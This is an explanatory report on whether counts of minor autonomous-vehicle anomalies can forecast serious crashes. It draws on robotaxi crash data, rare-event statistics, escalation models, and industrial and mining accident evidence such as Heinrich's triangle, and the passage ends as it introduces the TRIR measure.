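# Can minor autonomous vehicle anomalies forecast serious failures?

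## What are minor anomalies and serious failures, and why try to forecast one from the other?

A computer steers, brakes and accelerates a driverless car, using cameras and often radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). Several American companies run fleets of these cars as taxis. The largest operator is Waymo, a sister company of Google. Waymo's cars had covered 220 million miles with nobody at the wheel by March 2026, according to the trade publication Smart Cities Dive. Tesla opened a smaller robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, at first with an employee in each car as a safety monitor.

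SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (the car drives anywhere a human could). At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed, but a human must supervise throughout. From Level 3 upward, the system does the whole driving task within set conditions, though a Level 3 car may still ask a human to take over. A system at Levels 3 to 5 is called an automated driving system, or ADS.

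Autonomous vehicles produce many minor anomalies and very few serious failures. Here, a minor anomaly is any recorded anomaly that caused no serious harm, and a serious failure is an event that kills or seriously injures someone. Regulators, journalists and the companies themselves count minor anomalies partly because they hope these will warn of serious failures. Some people now have the same hope for AI agents, which are AI models that take actions with tools over many steps. For AI agents, a serious failure would be harm on a comparable scale.

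### From a takeover to a fatal crash

The mildest event on the scale is a takeover, in which a human takes control from the system, as when a test driver steers around a parked van that the car seems about to clip. (California's former rules used "disengagement" for takeovers that a technology failure or safety made necessary.) Abrupt manoeuvres, such as hard braking for a plastic bag that blows across the lane, are slightly more serious. Next is a stall, in which the car stops and cannot find a way to continue. *The illusion of driverless Teslas revealed by latest NHTSA report* (McDee, 2026) describes a Tesla stalling on a dead-end street in Houston in the late spring of 2026, based on filings to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator.

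Collisions come next in severity. In the same batch of filings, a Tesla in Dallas turned into a parking lot at 5 mph and hit a thin metal chain across the entrance. Fortune (2026) reports a harder collision, in which a Tesla robotaxi in Austin drove straight into a fixed object at 17 mph. Crashes that injure people are more serious. In July 2025, another Austin robotaxi hit an SUV while turning right at 2 mph. Tesla first filed the crash as property damage, then amended the report to show that someone had gone to hospital. The most serious failures are fatal crashes. Waymo's cars had been involved in two by the time the fleet reached about 127 million miles, though they were directly responsible for neither.

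The scale ranks events by harm, which is only loosely related to speed. In Austin, the 17 mph crash was much more violent than the 2 mph one, but the 2 mph crash put a person in hospital. A single incident can also include several events. When the Houston car stalled, its ADS requested help, and a remote operator took control over a cellular link. The car then drifted onto a grassy slope and bumped a tree stump at 2 mph. This stall, takeover and contact could be counted as one minor event or three, depending on who counts.

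### Three meanings of "forecast"

People who say that small events forecast large ones may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

One claim, about levels, is that a fleet with a high rate of minor events also has a high rate of serious ones, so ranking fleets by minor events would roughly rank them by deaths. Testing this requires data from many fleets, cities or road types, with enough serious crashes in each to rank them.

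Another claim is that when a fleet's rate of minor events rises or falls, its rate of serious ones later moves the same way. Safety managers want this from a leading indicator, a measure that changes before the harm it is meant to predict. Deaths are a lagging indicator, since the number changes only after people have died. This claim about change can fail even when the claim about levels holds. Suppose that well-run companies both scrape fewer bollards and kill fewer people. A regulator could then identify the safer companies by counting scrapes. But a badly run company that rewrote its parking software might halve its scrapes and still kill people at the same rate as before.

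The last claim is that a single minor event can reveal a fault that will later cause a serious failure, whatever the rate of minor events. In September 2025, a Tesla in Austin hit a metal chain at 6 mph, in circumstances that McDee calls identical to those of the Dallas crash the following spring. McDee concluded that Tesla's cameras cannot reliably detect thin, suspended barriers. If that diagnosis is right, these two minor collisions are enough to forecast a worse one, such as a car hitting a cable across a road at 40 mph, and it hardly matters how often the fleet scrapes things in general. The forecast has no basis if the diagnosis is wrong, however many scrapes of other kinds occur.

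The claims about levels and about change both concern rates, which need a denominator. This denominator is called exposure, the amount of activity in which an event could have happened, such as miles driven. Leaving it out can reverse a conclusion. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, the Tesla critic Motorhead (2026) counted 24 crashes in federal reports involving Tesla robotaxis with no monitor aboard. There were three a month from May to July 2026, then nine in August and six in September. The counts alone suggest that the fleet was getting worse, and Motorhead interpreted them that way.

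Tesla's mileage was growing very fast over the same months, however. The company reported 380,000 unsupervised miles in late July and a million about six weeks later (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*). Motorhead's own figure for the end of September is nearly two million. Between six and nine of the 24 crashes happened in the first 380,000 miles, or 16 to 24 per million miles. The other 15 to 18 happened in the next 1.6 million or so, or 9 to 11 per million. So the monthly count rose while the rate per mile, if anything, fell. The numbers are so small that the fall may be chance, and late filings could still add crashes to September, but these figures are not evidence that the rate per mile rose.

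Miles are not always the right denominator either. An empty robotaxi cannot injure a passenger, and around half of Waymo's mileage in California is with nobody inside. For that reason, Phil Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon professor who works on vehicle safety, would expect robotaxis to do only a third as much harm to their occupants as ordinary taxis, even if both drove equally well. Sometimes the denominator is unknown. McDee remarked that every remote intervention in Tesla's public crash reports had ended in a collision, but crash reports would leave out interventions that didn't. The right denominator is the total number of remote interventions, which McDee acknowledged Tesla does not disclose. Tesla announced its latest milestone, 10 million autonomous miles, on December 2, 2026, but Kothari noted in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it was unclear whether the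 total included supervised driving.

### Why serious crashes alone are slow evidence

Counting only serious crashes doesn't work well because they happen so rarely, and basic probability theory shows how large this problem is.

Suppose that a fleet has serious crashes at a constant average rate of λ per mile, each independent of the others. The number of crashes in n miles then follows the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events, under which the probability of exactly k crashes is

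P(k) = e^(−λn) (λn)^k / k!

For k = 0 this reduces to e^(−λn). Now suppose that the fleet drives n miles and has no crash. Very low values of λ fit that record easily, and high values fit it badly. A conventional place to draw the line is where a clean record would have had only a 5% chance of occurring:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λn = −ln(0.05) = 2.996, and λ ≈ 3/n.

If a fleet drives n miles without a crash, the 95% upper bound on its true crash rate is 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A fleet with a higher rate would have had at least a 95% chance of crashing at least once in those miles. The true rate may be far lower than the bound. The bound also assumes a constant rate, which is less plausible when a company keeps changing its software and adding cities.

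The rule of three requires a very large number of miles when the event is a death. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. It uses the binomial distribution, treating each mile as a trial that the car passes or fails. Driving n miles without failure gives confidence C = 1 − R^n that the chance of completing a mile without failure is at least R, so n = ln(1 − C)/ln(R). For rare failures and 95% confidence, this is approximately the rule of three. In 2013 there were 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no worse. That would take 100 cars, driving around the clock at 25 mph, twelve and a half years.

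That is the easy case, because it assumes no deaths. Once deaths occur, one has to estimate their rate, and the precision of the estimate depends on the number of deaths. Estimating a rate to within 20% at 95% confidence takes (1.96/0.2)², or about 96 deaths. At the human fatality rate, that many deaths would occur over 8.8 billion miles. Showing that a fleet is 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real, takes about 11 billion miles, or 215 billion if the fleet is only 5% safer.

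Kalra and Paddock ran the same sums for injuries and for crashes of any reported kind:

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles (2013) | Miles with no event to show a rate no worse | Miles to measure the rate within 20% | Miles to show a 20% improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 8.8 billion | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 125 million | 161 million |
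| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 51 million | 65 million |

The more common an event is, the fewer miles a fleet must drive to measure its rate. Reported crashes are about 174 times as frequent as deaths, so a fleet can answer a question about crashes in about 1/174 of the miles it would need for deaths. Hard braking and takeovers are even more common, and a company could measure their rates accurately within weeks. However, this calculation doesn't show whether findings about minor events also apply to deaths. Google's early test fleet drove about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015 and had 11 crashes, two with injuries and none fatal. An outside team found that the fleet might have fewer property-damage-only crashes than human drivers, but could draw no conclusion about injuries or deaths.

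Human drivers are hardly any safer now than when Kalra and Paddock wrote. NHTSA put the American rate for 2025 at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, with an estimated 36,640 people killed, in *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*. Its estimate for the first quarter of 2026, in *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026), is 0.99, but the rate in winter can be lower than the rate for the full year. In 2014 it was 0.99 in the first quarter and 1.08 for the year, according to the agency's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate*. The National Safety Council, a non-profit, separately estimated 1.12 for the first half of 2026 in *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026*. At 1.10, the fatality-free distance is still a little over 270 million miles.

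Waymo's 220 million miles are now close to that distance, which looked out of reach in 2016, but the lower bound assumes no deaths and Waymo's record includes some, so the bound no longer helps. *More On Robotaxis* (2026), a blog post that collects criticism of the industry's statistics, quotes Matthew Raifman, a road-safety researcher at Berkeley, who divided Waymo's 127 million miles by its two fatal crashes and got a worse figure than the average American driver's. His arithmetic is correct, but the result is almost uninformative because two events in 127 million miles are compatible, at 95% confidence, with any true rate from about 0.2 to 5.7 per 100 million miles, or from a fifth of the human rate to five times it. Trent Victor, who speaks for Waymo on safety, acknowledged that the mileage was not yet sufficient for conclusions about fatal crashes alone, and Koopman estimated that a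 clear comparison would take around 2 billion miles.

One objection to Kalra and Paddock is that they treat a car as though only its mileage were known. A researcher who had reworked the problem with colleagues made this point in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a system safety mailing list. Developers take many precautions before a car reaches the road, so the realistic question is how much the driving adds to the confidence they already had. In a simple version of this idea, the earlier evidence is worth as much as m miles without a failure (formally, an exponential prior on the failure rate with mean 1/m). After n more failure-free miles, there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 3/(m + n). A developer who could justify an m of 200 million would need only about 75 million more failure-free miles to be 95% confident that the car at least matches the human fatality rate.

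Nearly three-quarters of the case then rests on the 200 million, which must be justified. The same researcher conceded that strong claims remain hard to prove and that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on confidence before it. Minor events might be one source of the earlier evidence, but only if they carry information about serious ones.

### Tesla's 380,000 miles

In July 2026, Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's vice president of AI software, told investors that the company's robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles in six cities with "zero notable incidents" (Fox Business, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). He offered this as support for Tesla's camera-only approach to driving.

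By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the rate of notable incidents is 3/380,000, or about 7.9 per million miles. Human drivers in Kalra and Paddock's figures had 0.77 reported injuries per million miles, so the clean record is compatible with a fleet that injures people ten times as often as they do. The human rate for crashes of every kind, including an allowance for unreported ones, is 3.8 per million miles, and the record is compatible even with a notable-incident rate twice that high.

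Average human drivers would be expected to have 0.29 reported injuries in 380,000 miles, so the probability of having none is e^(−0.29), or about 75%. If "notable" meant an injury, three out of four fleets of ordinary drivers could have made Tesla's announcement after the same distance. Crashes with serious injuries are rarer, so their absence over that distance is even weaker evidence. These human rates are national averages over all kinds of road, and a benchmark for city streets would differ somewhat, but the injury rate would have to be about ten times higher for 380,000 miles without an injury to be persuasive.

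The count of zero depends on what Tesla meant by "notable", which it did not define. Elluswamy added that any reported incidents were cases of "other actors impacting us when we were stationary". That is hard to reconcile with the federal filings. Motorhead counts at least six crashes with no monitor aboard by the end of June, and the batch McDee described that month includes crashes in which a Tesla hit a tree stump in Houston and a chain in Dallas. Perhaps Tesla considered a 2 mph bump too minor to count, or attributed the Houston crash to the remote operator, although Motorhead found that Tesla had reported the automated system as engaged in all its remote-driving crashes. The same miles yield a rate of either zero or at least 16 per million, depending on which crashes count as notable.

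By the end of September, after nearly two million miles, the driverless fleet had had a crash that put someone in hospital, so its record was no longer clean under any definition of "notable". If "notable" had meant a hospital visit all along, one such crash in two million miles would still be better evidence of safety than none in 380,000. With one event instead of none, the Poisson upper bound is 4.74/n, which for two million miles is 2.4 per million. That is three times the human rate for reported injuries of any kind.

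## What must be true for counts of minor events to predict serious ones?

Serious crashes are too rare to measure quickly, so the case for counting minor events depends on how the two are connected. A simple model makes the connection explicit. Sort a fleet's minor events into kinds, such as low-speed contacts from behind or conflicts at intersections. For each kind, let r be the number of events per 10 million miles and p the escalation probability, the chance that an event of that kind turns into a serious one. Some serious events have no minor forerunner, as when a car fails to detect an unlit trailer across its lane and hits it without braking. Let u be the rate of those. The expected number of serious events per 10 million miles is then

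S = r₁p₁ + r₂p₂ + … + rₖpₖ + u

Traffic engineers have long estimated crashes from counts of one kind of minor event, the conflict, in which two road users come so close that they would collide if neither changed speed or direction. They multiply the number of conflicts by a crash-to-conflict ratio. Hauer and Garder (1986), in *Research into the Validity of the Traffic Conflicts Technique*, pointed out that this works only if researchers can estimate the ratio precisely enough and if it is stable across the places or periods they compare.

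Predicting serious events from the total count alone requires a stronger assumption. Let N be the total number of minor events per 10 million miles, and P the average escalation probability, weighted by how common each kind of event is. Then S = NP + u. If N falls by 40%, S falls by 40% only if P stays the same and u is negligible or also falls by 40%. P depends on the mix of kinds and on each kind's escalation probability, so both must be stable unless their changes cancel out.

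### A falling count and a rising risk

Suppose that a company replaces Version 1 of its driving software with Version 2. The figures below are invented, and u is zero.

| Kind of event | Escalation probability | Version 1: events per 10 million miles | Version 1: expected serious events | Version 2: events per 10 million miles | Version 2: expected serious events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-speed rear contacts | 0.001 | 90 | 0.09 | 45 | 0.045 |
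| Intersection conflicts | 0.05 | 10 | 0.50 | 15 | 0.75 |
| Total | | 100 | 0.59 | 60 | 0.795 |

The total number of minor events falls by 40%, while expected serious events rise by 35%. Rear contacts make up 90% of Version 1's minor events but only 15% of its expected serious ones, so halving them reduces expected serious events only slightly. The extra intersection conflicts increase them by much more.

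The company would detect the improvement long before the deterioration. In 10 million miles with each version, a fall from 100 events to 60 is about three times its standard error. The company would have to drive about 2.6 billion miles with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise in serious events. If it counted intersection conflicts separately, about 78 million miles per version would be enough to detect their rise. Counting each kind of event separately is therefore much better than counting only the total, provided somebody knows which kinds are dangerous.

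The 50-fold gap between the two escalation probabilities is plausible. Knipling and af Wåhlberg's *The Heterogeneity Principle* cites results from SHRP2, a large American study that put cameras and sensors in volunteers' cars. Rear-end collisions made up 54% of the 98 most severe crashes and 12% of 597 minor contacts. Running off the road made up 12% of the severe crashes and 64% of the minor contacts. There were therefore about 0.7 severe rear-end crashes per minor one and 0.03 severe road departures per minor one, a 24-fold difference. These ratios are not escalation probabilities, because a severe crash need not have begun as a minor one. "Severe" is also relative, since only 7% of all the crashes in the study had significant potential for injury.

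Knipling and af Wåhlberg conclude that researchers should assume that serious and minor crashes have different causes until someone shows otherwise. They dispute the view of the industrial safety engineer H. W. Heinrich that minor and serious accidents mostly have identical causes. Part of their evidence concerns human failings, such as drunkenness, that driverless cars don't share. They cite an Australian study in which 66% of fatal car crashes involved extreme or illegal behaviour, compared with 18% of non-fatal ones. This evidence is a good reason not to apply severity ratios from human drivers to driverless cars, but it doesn't show that the causes of driverless cars' crashes differ as much with severity.

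Their objection is also weaker against narrow comparisons. Knipling accepted in an earlier paper, *Naturalistic Driving Events*, that researchers could model a specific minor event against a specific kind of crash, such as hard braking against forward collisions in traffic. He objected to mixed collections in which researchers choose the event types and set the triggers, so that the mix reflects their choices and not the pattern of real crashes.

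### Why escalation probabilities change

Davis, Hourdos and Xiong, in *Outline of a Causal Theory of Traffic Conflicts and Collisions*, explain where an escalation probability comes from. Their model has three parts: the conditions when a conflict begins (speeds, distances, reaction times), the evasive action that a driver takes, and the outcome. For any set of conditions, there is a weakest action that still prevents a crash. Davis and colleagues use this as their scale of severity. A conflict that light braking can resolve is mild, and one that demands nearly all the car's braking power is severe. The probability of a crash is then a sum over severity levels:

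P(crash) = Σ P(conflict is at level j) × P(action is too weak | level j)

This has the same form as the escalation model, but it predicts collisions of any kind, so predicting serious injuries requires a further factor, the chance that a collision causes one. It shows that p depends on how the driver reacts as well as on the traffic situation. In a driverless car, the driver is software that the company keeps updating. An update that makes the car brake later would raise p for every conflict that requires hard braking, even if the number of conflicts stayed the same.

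Davis and colleagues applied the theory to five near misses on Interstate 94 in which a driver stopped behind another vehicle without hitting it. They used video to reconstruct how hard each driver had to brake, then calculated the chance of a crash if the driver had braked like people in tests of surprise braking. The chance was zero for three of the events, 0.004 for the fourth and 0.138 for the fifth, where the driver had to brake at more than half a g. The expected number of crashes was therefore 0.142, and the fifth event accounted for 97% of it. The sample is tiny, but it shows that a count of near misses might convey little about the risk of a crash.

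How an event is defined matters as much. Davis and colleagues describe Swedish research at an urban intersection that counted any conflict less than 1.5 seconds from collision as serious. Roughly one in 100,000 of those conflicts led to a crash. Davis and colleagues also cite studies from the 1980s, some of which found that crashes rose as conflicts increased, some that crashes fell, and some that the two were unrelated. Such contradictory results would be expected if researchers counted mild and severe conflicts together and the proportions differed between sites.

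The theory assumes that a stronger evasive action never causes a crash that a weaker one would have avoided. This is doubtful for automated cars, since a car that brakes hard for a plastic bag may be struck from behind. *New Traffic Conflict Measure Based on a Potential Outcome Model* (2019) adds a category for drivers who crash only because they react. That category could be important for a fleet prone to false alarms, where hard braking would cause crashes as well as indicate danger.

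### Serious events with no forerunner

Many detection systems record a minor event only when someone reacts, for example by braking hard or swerving, so they can miss situations in which nobody reacts. Knipling compared 915 truck events of this kind with a nationally representative sample of injury and fatal truck crashes. The truck made no avoidance manoeuvre in 1.5% of the events and in 44% of the crashes. The driver had fallen asleep in one of the events (0.1%) and in 3.8% of the crashes. A fleet operator who counted hard braking would learn almost nothing about sleepy drivers, and a drop in hard braking might even mean that more drivers were falling asleep.

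The 100-Car study, which recorded 100 American drivers for more than a year, shows a similar pattern among car drivers. *New Traffic Conflict Measure* tabulates its rear-end conflicts. The following driver took evasive action in 6,142 of them, and 8 of those (0.13%) ended in a crash. In 36 others, the driver did nothing, and 7 of those (19%) ended in a crash. The crash rate was about 150 times higher when the driver did nothing, though this gap is probably exaggerated, because a harmless event in which nobody reacts is less likely to trigger a sensor.

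An automated car can fail to detect an object or misjudge what the object will do, and its log may then show a smooth drive until the first impact. A fleet's u is small only if its dangerous perception failures usually also produce something that the dataset records.

### The circularity problem

Weighting each kind of event by its escalation probability would correct for changes in the mix of events. But estimating those probabilities directly requires counting how many events of each kind become serious.

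As with any rare event, measuring an escalation probability to within 20% takes about 96 serious events. For the example's intersection conflicts, where p = 0.05, that means 1,920 conflicts, or about 1.9 billion miles of driving by Version 1. By then, the fleet would have had about 113 serious events of all kinds, and the company could measure its serious-event rate directly to the same precision. Rear contacts would take almost 11 billion miles. Measuring these probabilities helps only if they also hold for later software or other fleets, which is the assumption that needed testing.

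Injury-risk models partly solve this problem. Researchers fit them to past crashes to estimate the chance of injury from features such as the change in speed at impact. Crashes involving human drivers are a reasonable source of data, since the same impact should injure a person equally whoever was driving. However, the models cover only the step from collision to injury, so they cannot estimate how many crashes to expect from a near miss. They also need the right features. *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* (2026), a study of injury severity in crashes of automated driving systems, found that crashes with no injury differed from those with minor injury mainly in the movements of the two parties and the type of crash partner, while moderate and worse injuries had a different pattern. A model that used only speed would miss much of these differences.

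*Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation* (2026) tested the earlier step, from conflict to collision, in two kinds of simulated traffic. Conflicts from a machine-learning model of driver behaviour, extrapolated with extreme value theory (a statistical method for estimating rare extremes from milder observations), gave crash predictions in line with real crash data, while conflicts from a rule-based model gave no meaningful predictions. Crashes taken directly from the machine-learning simulation also predicted real crashes badly, which suggests that the model reproduced near misses realistically but not collisions. All of these findings required real crash records for comparison.

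According to *Simulating the Unseen* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025), one reason simulated crashes go wrong is that simulators usually vary conditions independently, so they rarely produce dangerous combinations such as a slippery road, late braking and poor visibility. A simulator can therefore match everyday traffic closely and still miss fatal collisions. Adding more simulated miles doesn't help if those combinations remain too rare.

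Even with good data on near misses, nobody can observe whether a near miss would have been a crash if the driver had acted differently. Estimates therefore depend on assumptions, and *New Traffic Conflict Measure* shows how much. It considers conflicts in which a crash happens if the driver does nothing and does not happen if the driver acts. Assuming that all 6,178 of the 100-Car rear-end events were of this type, the chance that such a conflict ends in a crash is either 0.24% or 0.58%, depending on whether one counts the crashes or the drivers who did nothing. (The two should be equal if the assumption is exactly right.) Under weaker assumptions about the same events, the chance is at most 0.11% and could be zero. These estimates are good enough to show that evasive action usually works, but a forecast of serious crashes based on them would vary as widely as they do.

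### How chance hides a real link

Even if none of these problems arises and each fleet's rate of minor events is exactly proportional to its underlying danger, a comparison of fleets could show only a weak correlation between minor and serious events, because there are so few serious ones.

Let m now stand for the number of serious events that a fleet should expect over some period, and x for the number that occurs. Nobody can observe m. *The Swedish Traffic Conflict Technique* (2018), a manual for observers, makes the point that even an accident count is therefore only an indirect measure of safety. If x follows a Poisson distribution around m, the variance of x across fleets is

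Var(x) = Var(m) + E(m)

where E(m) is the average of m. The first term is the real difference between fleets and the second is chance. Hauer (1990), in *Empirical Bayes Approach to the Estimation of "Unsafety"*, uses this relation to separate the two. Chance variation in x has nothing to do with minor events, so it adds to the variance of x without adding to its covariance with them. The observed correlation is therefore the true one multiplied by

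√[Var(m) / (Var(m) + E(m))]

If fleets average one serious event each and the standard deviation of m is 0.5, the factor is √(0.25/1.25), or about 0.45. The true differences between fleets are large, since a fleet with an m of 1.5 is three times as dangerous as one with an m of 0.5. Yet even a perfect predictor would have a correlation of only 0.45 with the record. A researcher would need about 37 fleets to have an 80% chance of distinguishing that correlation from zero, and there are far fewer driverless taxi operators than that. Researchers could instead wait for more data, but every fleet would have to drive 17 times as much to raise the factor to 0.9.

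Hauer's own data include a stronger case. Of roughly 10,000 similar American rail crossings in 1980, 9,770 had no accident, 160 had one, eight had two and one had three. The counts had a mean of 0.0181 and a variance of 0.0199, so real differences between crossings account for 0.0018 of the variance. The factor is about 0.30, even though the standard deviation of m was more than twice its mean.

A weak correlation between counts of minor and serious events is poor evidence that minor events are useless for prediction, and no evidence that they are useful. Researchers should compare it with the highest correlation they could expect, given random variation in the counts, if the underlying rates were perfectly correlated. If that ceiling is 0.45, an observed correlation of 0.2 implies a true one of about 0.44, with a wide margin of error. Raw counts can also correlate strongly when the rates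 per mile are unrelated, because large fleets have more events of every kind.

Hauer's method also shows where minor events could be useful. It estimates an entity's m as a weighted average of its own record and the mean for similar entities, with weight E(m)/(E(m) + Var(m)) on the mean. That weight is 0.8 in the fleet example, so a fleet with three serious events gets an estimate of 1.4 and one with none gets 0.8. Because the mean for similar fleets has so much weight, replacing it with a better starting estimate would be valuable. A minor-event rate could help provide one if earlier data had shown how that rate relates to m.

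### What happens when people are rewarded for a lower count

A count of minor events starts as a by-product of driving, but what it measures can change once a regulator, an investor or a bonus scheme rewards a company for lowering it. This problem is often called Goodhart's law.

In the example, preventing an intersection conflict avoids 50 times as much serious harm as preventing a rear contact, but each lowers the total by one. If rear contacts are cheaper to fix, a company that wants a lower total will fix those first and end up with something like Version 2, even if everyone is honest. Knipling and af Wåhlberg cite industrial programmes that changed workers' behaviour and reduced minor injuries far more than major ones. This can happen without rewards, since the programmes may simply have reached the hazards that cause small injuries, but rewards for a lower total would push in the same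 direction.

A company can also lower its count by raising its reporting threshold. If the 45 mildest contacts no longer qualify, Version 1's total falls from 100 to 55 while its expected serious events stay at 0.59. Differences in reporting have a large effect even when no one has an incentive to lower the count. According to Li and colleagues, police reports miss 30% to 40% of minor or non-injury crashes, so a fleet that logged every one of its own would appear to have about 1.4 to 1.7 times as many as equally careful drivers in police data.

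The most harmful possibility is that the reward changes how test drivers behave. Taking over from the system may prevent a crash. If every takeover hurts the company's reputation, the driver has a reason to wait longer. There will be fewer takeovers, but the remaining ones will come later and need harder braking, so a larger share will fail. In the model, the fall in N causes P to rise. Separating events by kind would not fix this, because takeovers of the same kind have become more dangerous.

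### What to check in a dataset

- Does the dataset separate events by kind, at least by crash partner, type of road and speed? If it gives only a total, look for signs that the mix has shifted between the periods or fleets under comparison.
- Where do the escalation probabilities come from? Figures from human drivers, a simulator or an older software version need a test on the current fleet's own crashes.
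- Take each serious event that has already happened and search the earlier records for minor events of the same kind. The share with none is a rough estimate of how much a count of minor events would miss.
- Check that the reporting threshold and the measure of exposure are the same throughout. A change in either can look like a change in safety.
- Before interpreting a correlation, work out its ceiling from the number of serious events. With fewer than one per fleet, the ceiling is usually low.
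- Find out who benefits from a lower count and when the benefit began. Data from before that date may say little about the relationship afterwards.
- Ask whether the forecaster fixed the kinds and weights before seeing the serious events. With a handful of crashes and many possible groupings, someone can nearly always find a minor event that seems to have predicted them.

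## Do small accidents predict large ones in other industries?

Driverless cars have had too few serious crashes for anyone to check whether the probability that a minor anomaly leads to a serious crash stays the same across years and fleets. Factories, mines and airlines have much longer records, and safety managers there have argued since 1931 about whether small accidents predict large ones. That year Heinrich, who worked for the Travelers Insurance Company, estimated in *Industrial Accident Prevention* that out of every 330 accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Trainers usually draw this as a triangle with the major injury at the top.

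Frank Bird drew up another version in 1966, using 1.7 million accident reports from almost 300 companies. For each serious injury, he counted 10 minor injuries, 30 accidents that damaged property and 600 near misses. Heinrich believed that minor injuries were the best evidence of what causes accidents. Many managers went further and assumed that halving the small accidents would halve the serious ones.

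### Heinrich's missing files

Nobody can check the original ratio, because Heinrich's files have disappeared. According to the safety consultant Fred Manuele (2011), in *Reviewing Heinrich*, a fifth edition was published after Heinrich's death, and its co-author had only the earlier editions to work from. The sample size is also unclear. Heinrich's first three editions mention only an "absorbing study", the fourth (1959) mentions more than 5,000 cases, and later writers have put the number at 50,000 or 75,000. If there were 5,000 cases in the proportions of the triangle, about 4,500 were accidents in which nobody got hurt, and Manuele doubts that employers in the 1920s kept files on those.

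Heinrich also changed his description of the 330 accidents without citing new data. He wrote in 1931 that they all had the same cause, in the second edition that they were "of the same kind", and in the third that they also involved the same person. Manuele's counterexample is a construction worker who backs into an open hole on the tenth floor. Under Heinrich's ratio, the worker would have a ten-in-eleven chance of escaping injury.

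The word "major" has caused further confusion. Heinrich counted an injury as major if the employer reported it to an insurer or to the state compensation commissioner, and as minor if it needed only first aid, so most of his major injuries were far from fatal. Manuele describes a safety director who, after a year with one death and 30 injuries that kept people off work, thought the company had confirmed the triangle, even though all 31 cases were major by Heinrich's definition.

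The ratio of minor to severe accidents also varies widely between kinds of work. British figures from the mid-1990s show 2,754 minor injuries for each death, while a study of work in confined spaces found only 1.2 minor injuries for each serious injury or death. Almost any collection of accidents will form some sort of triangle, since mild accidents are usually more common than severe ones, so the shape is not evidence that preventing minor accidents will reduce severe ones.

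To test that inference, Manuele compared American workers' compensation claims from 1999 and 2003. Claims under $2,000 fell the most. Claims of $10,000 to $50,000 fell only about a third as much, and those above $50,000 about a fifth as much. Cost is a rough measure of severity, and medical inflation can push similar injuries into higher brackets even after an adjustment for general prices. Still, the large gap is evidence against the idea that small and large injuries fall in proportion. It does not rule out a weaker link, because the expensive claims fell too.

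Manuele goes further and argues that serious injuries usually have different causes from minor ones. He relies partly on his reading of more than 1,700 investigation reports, but he says about 80% of them gave inadequate information about causes, so his claim is almost as hard to check as Heinrich's.

### Twenty-seven thousand mines

American mining provides much better data, because every mine must by law report its injuries to the federal government, along with certain dangerous events that hurt nobody, such as roof falls, fires and hoist failures. *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) used these reports to test whether the number of lesser events at a mine in one year predicted a death there in the next. It followed 27,446 mines from 2000 to 2012 and found 668 cases in which a mine had at least one death during a year.

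The results are odds ratios, which are nearly the same as ratios of probabilities when the outcome is rare. An odds ratio of 1.10 means that each additional event is associated with about a 10% higher chance of a death the following year.

| Event at the mine in the previous year | Number in the data | Odds ratio, each kind of event alone | Odds ratio, controlling for hours worked and the other events |
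|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 1,613 | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 99,643 | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Other reportable injury | 47,643 | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Reportable event with no injury | 22,140 | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Taken alone, each kind of event predicted deaths, but most of that effect came from exposure. Once Yorio and Moore controlled for hours worked, the two categories of ordinary injury, which made up 86% of the events, no longer predicted deaths, while permanently disabling injuries and events with no injury still did.

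Mines that went on to have a death had reported no-injury events at nearly seven times the hourly rate of other mines, compared with about twice the rate for injuries with lost days. The reporting threshold probably explains why no-injury events predicted deaths better. Mines have to report an event that hurts nobody only if it is on a list of serious hazards. About three-quarters of the no-injury reports were falls of rock from the roof or working face, which, as Yorio and Moore point out, could easily have killed someone.

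The roof falls may be predictive partly because they indicate which mines are underground. Almost half the mines in the data were sand and gravel operations, which are mostly open pits with no roof to fall. Yorio and Moore's model did not include the type of mine, so some of the predictive power could come from underground mines being more dangerous in general.

The prediction is also of limited use for any single mine. Only about three mines in 1,000 had a death in a given year, and a 37% increase in the odds raises that to about four. Mines that had deaths averaged 0.09 permanently disabling injuries the year before, so at least nine in ten had none in that earlier year.

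Yorio and Moore's results fit the triangle better when they sorted mines by the total number of workdays lost to injury. After they controlled for hours worked, the odds of a death the next year were 2.69 times as high at mines that had lost more than 100 days as at mines that had lost none. Mines that had lost 1 to 16 days were no more likely to have a death than mines that had lost none. But Yorio and Moore chose the boundaries between groups after trying several, which tends to make a result look stronger than it is.

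They conclude that a mine with fewer minor incidents should expect fewer deaths, though by an unknown proportion. This goes further than their design supports, because the design mixes differences between mines with changes at the same mine. It better supports the claim that mines with more of certain events are more dangerous than the claim that a mine will save lives by reducing those events.

### Recordable injuries in construction

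The most common safety statistic in American industry is the total recordable incident rate, or TRIR. It is the number of injuries and illnesses needing more than first aid per 200,000 hours worked, about a year's work for 100 people. Companies use it to choose contractors and judge managers. *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2021) tested whether TRIR is suited to these uses, with 15 years of monthly records from ten construction companies.

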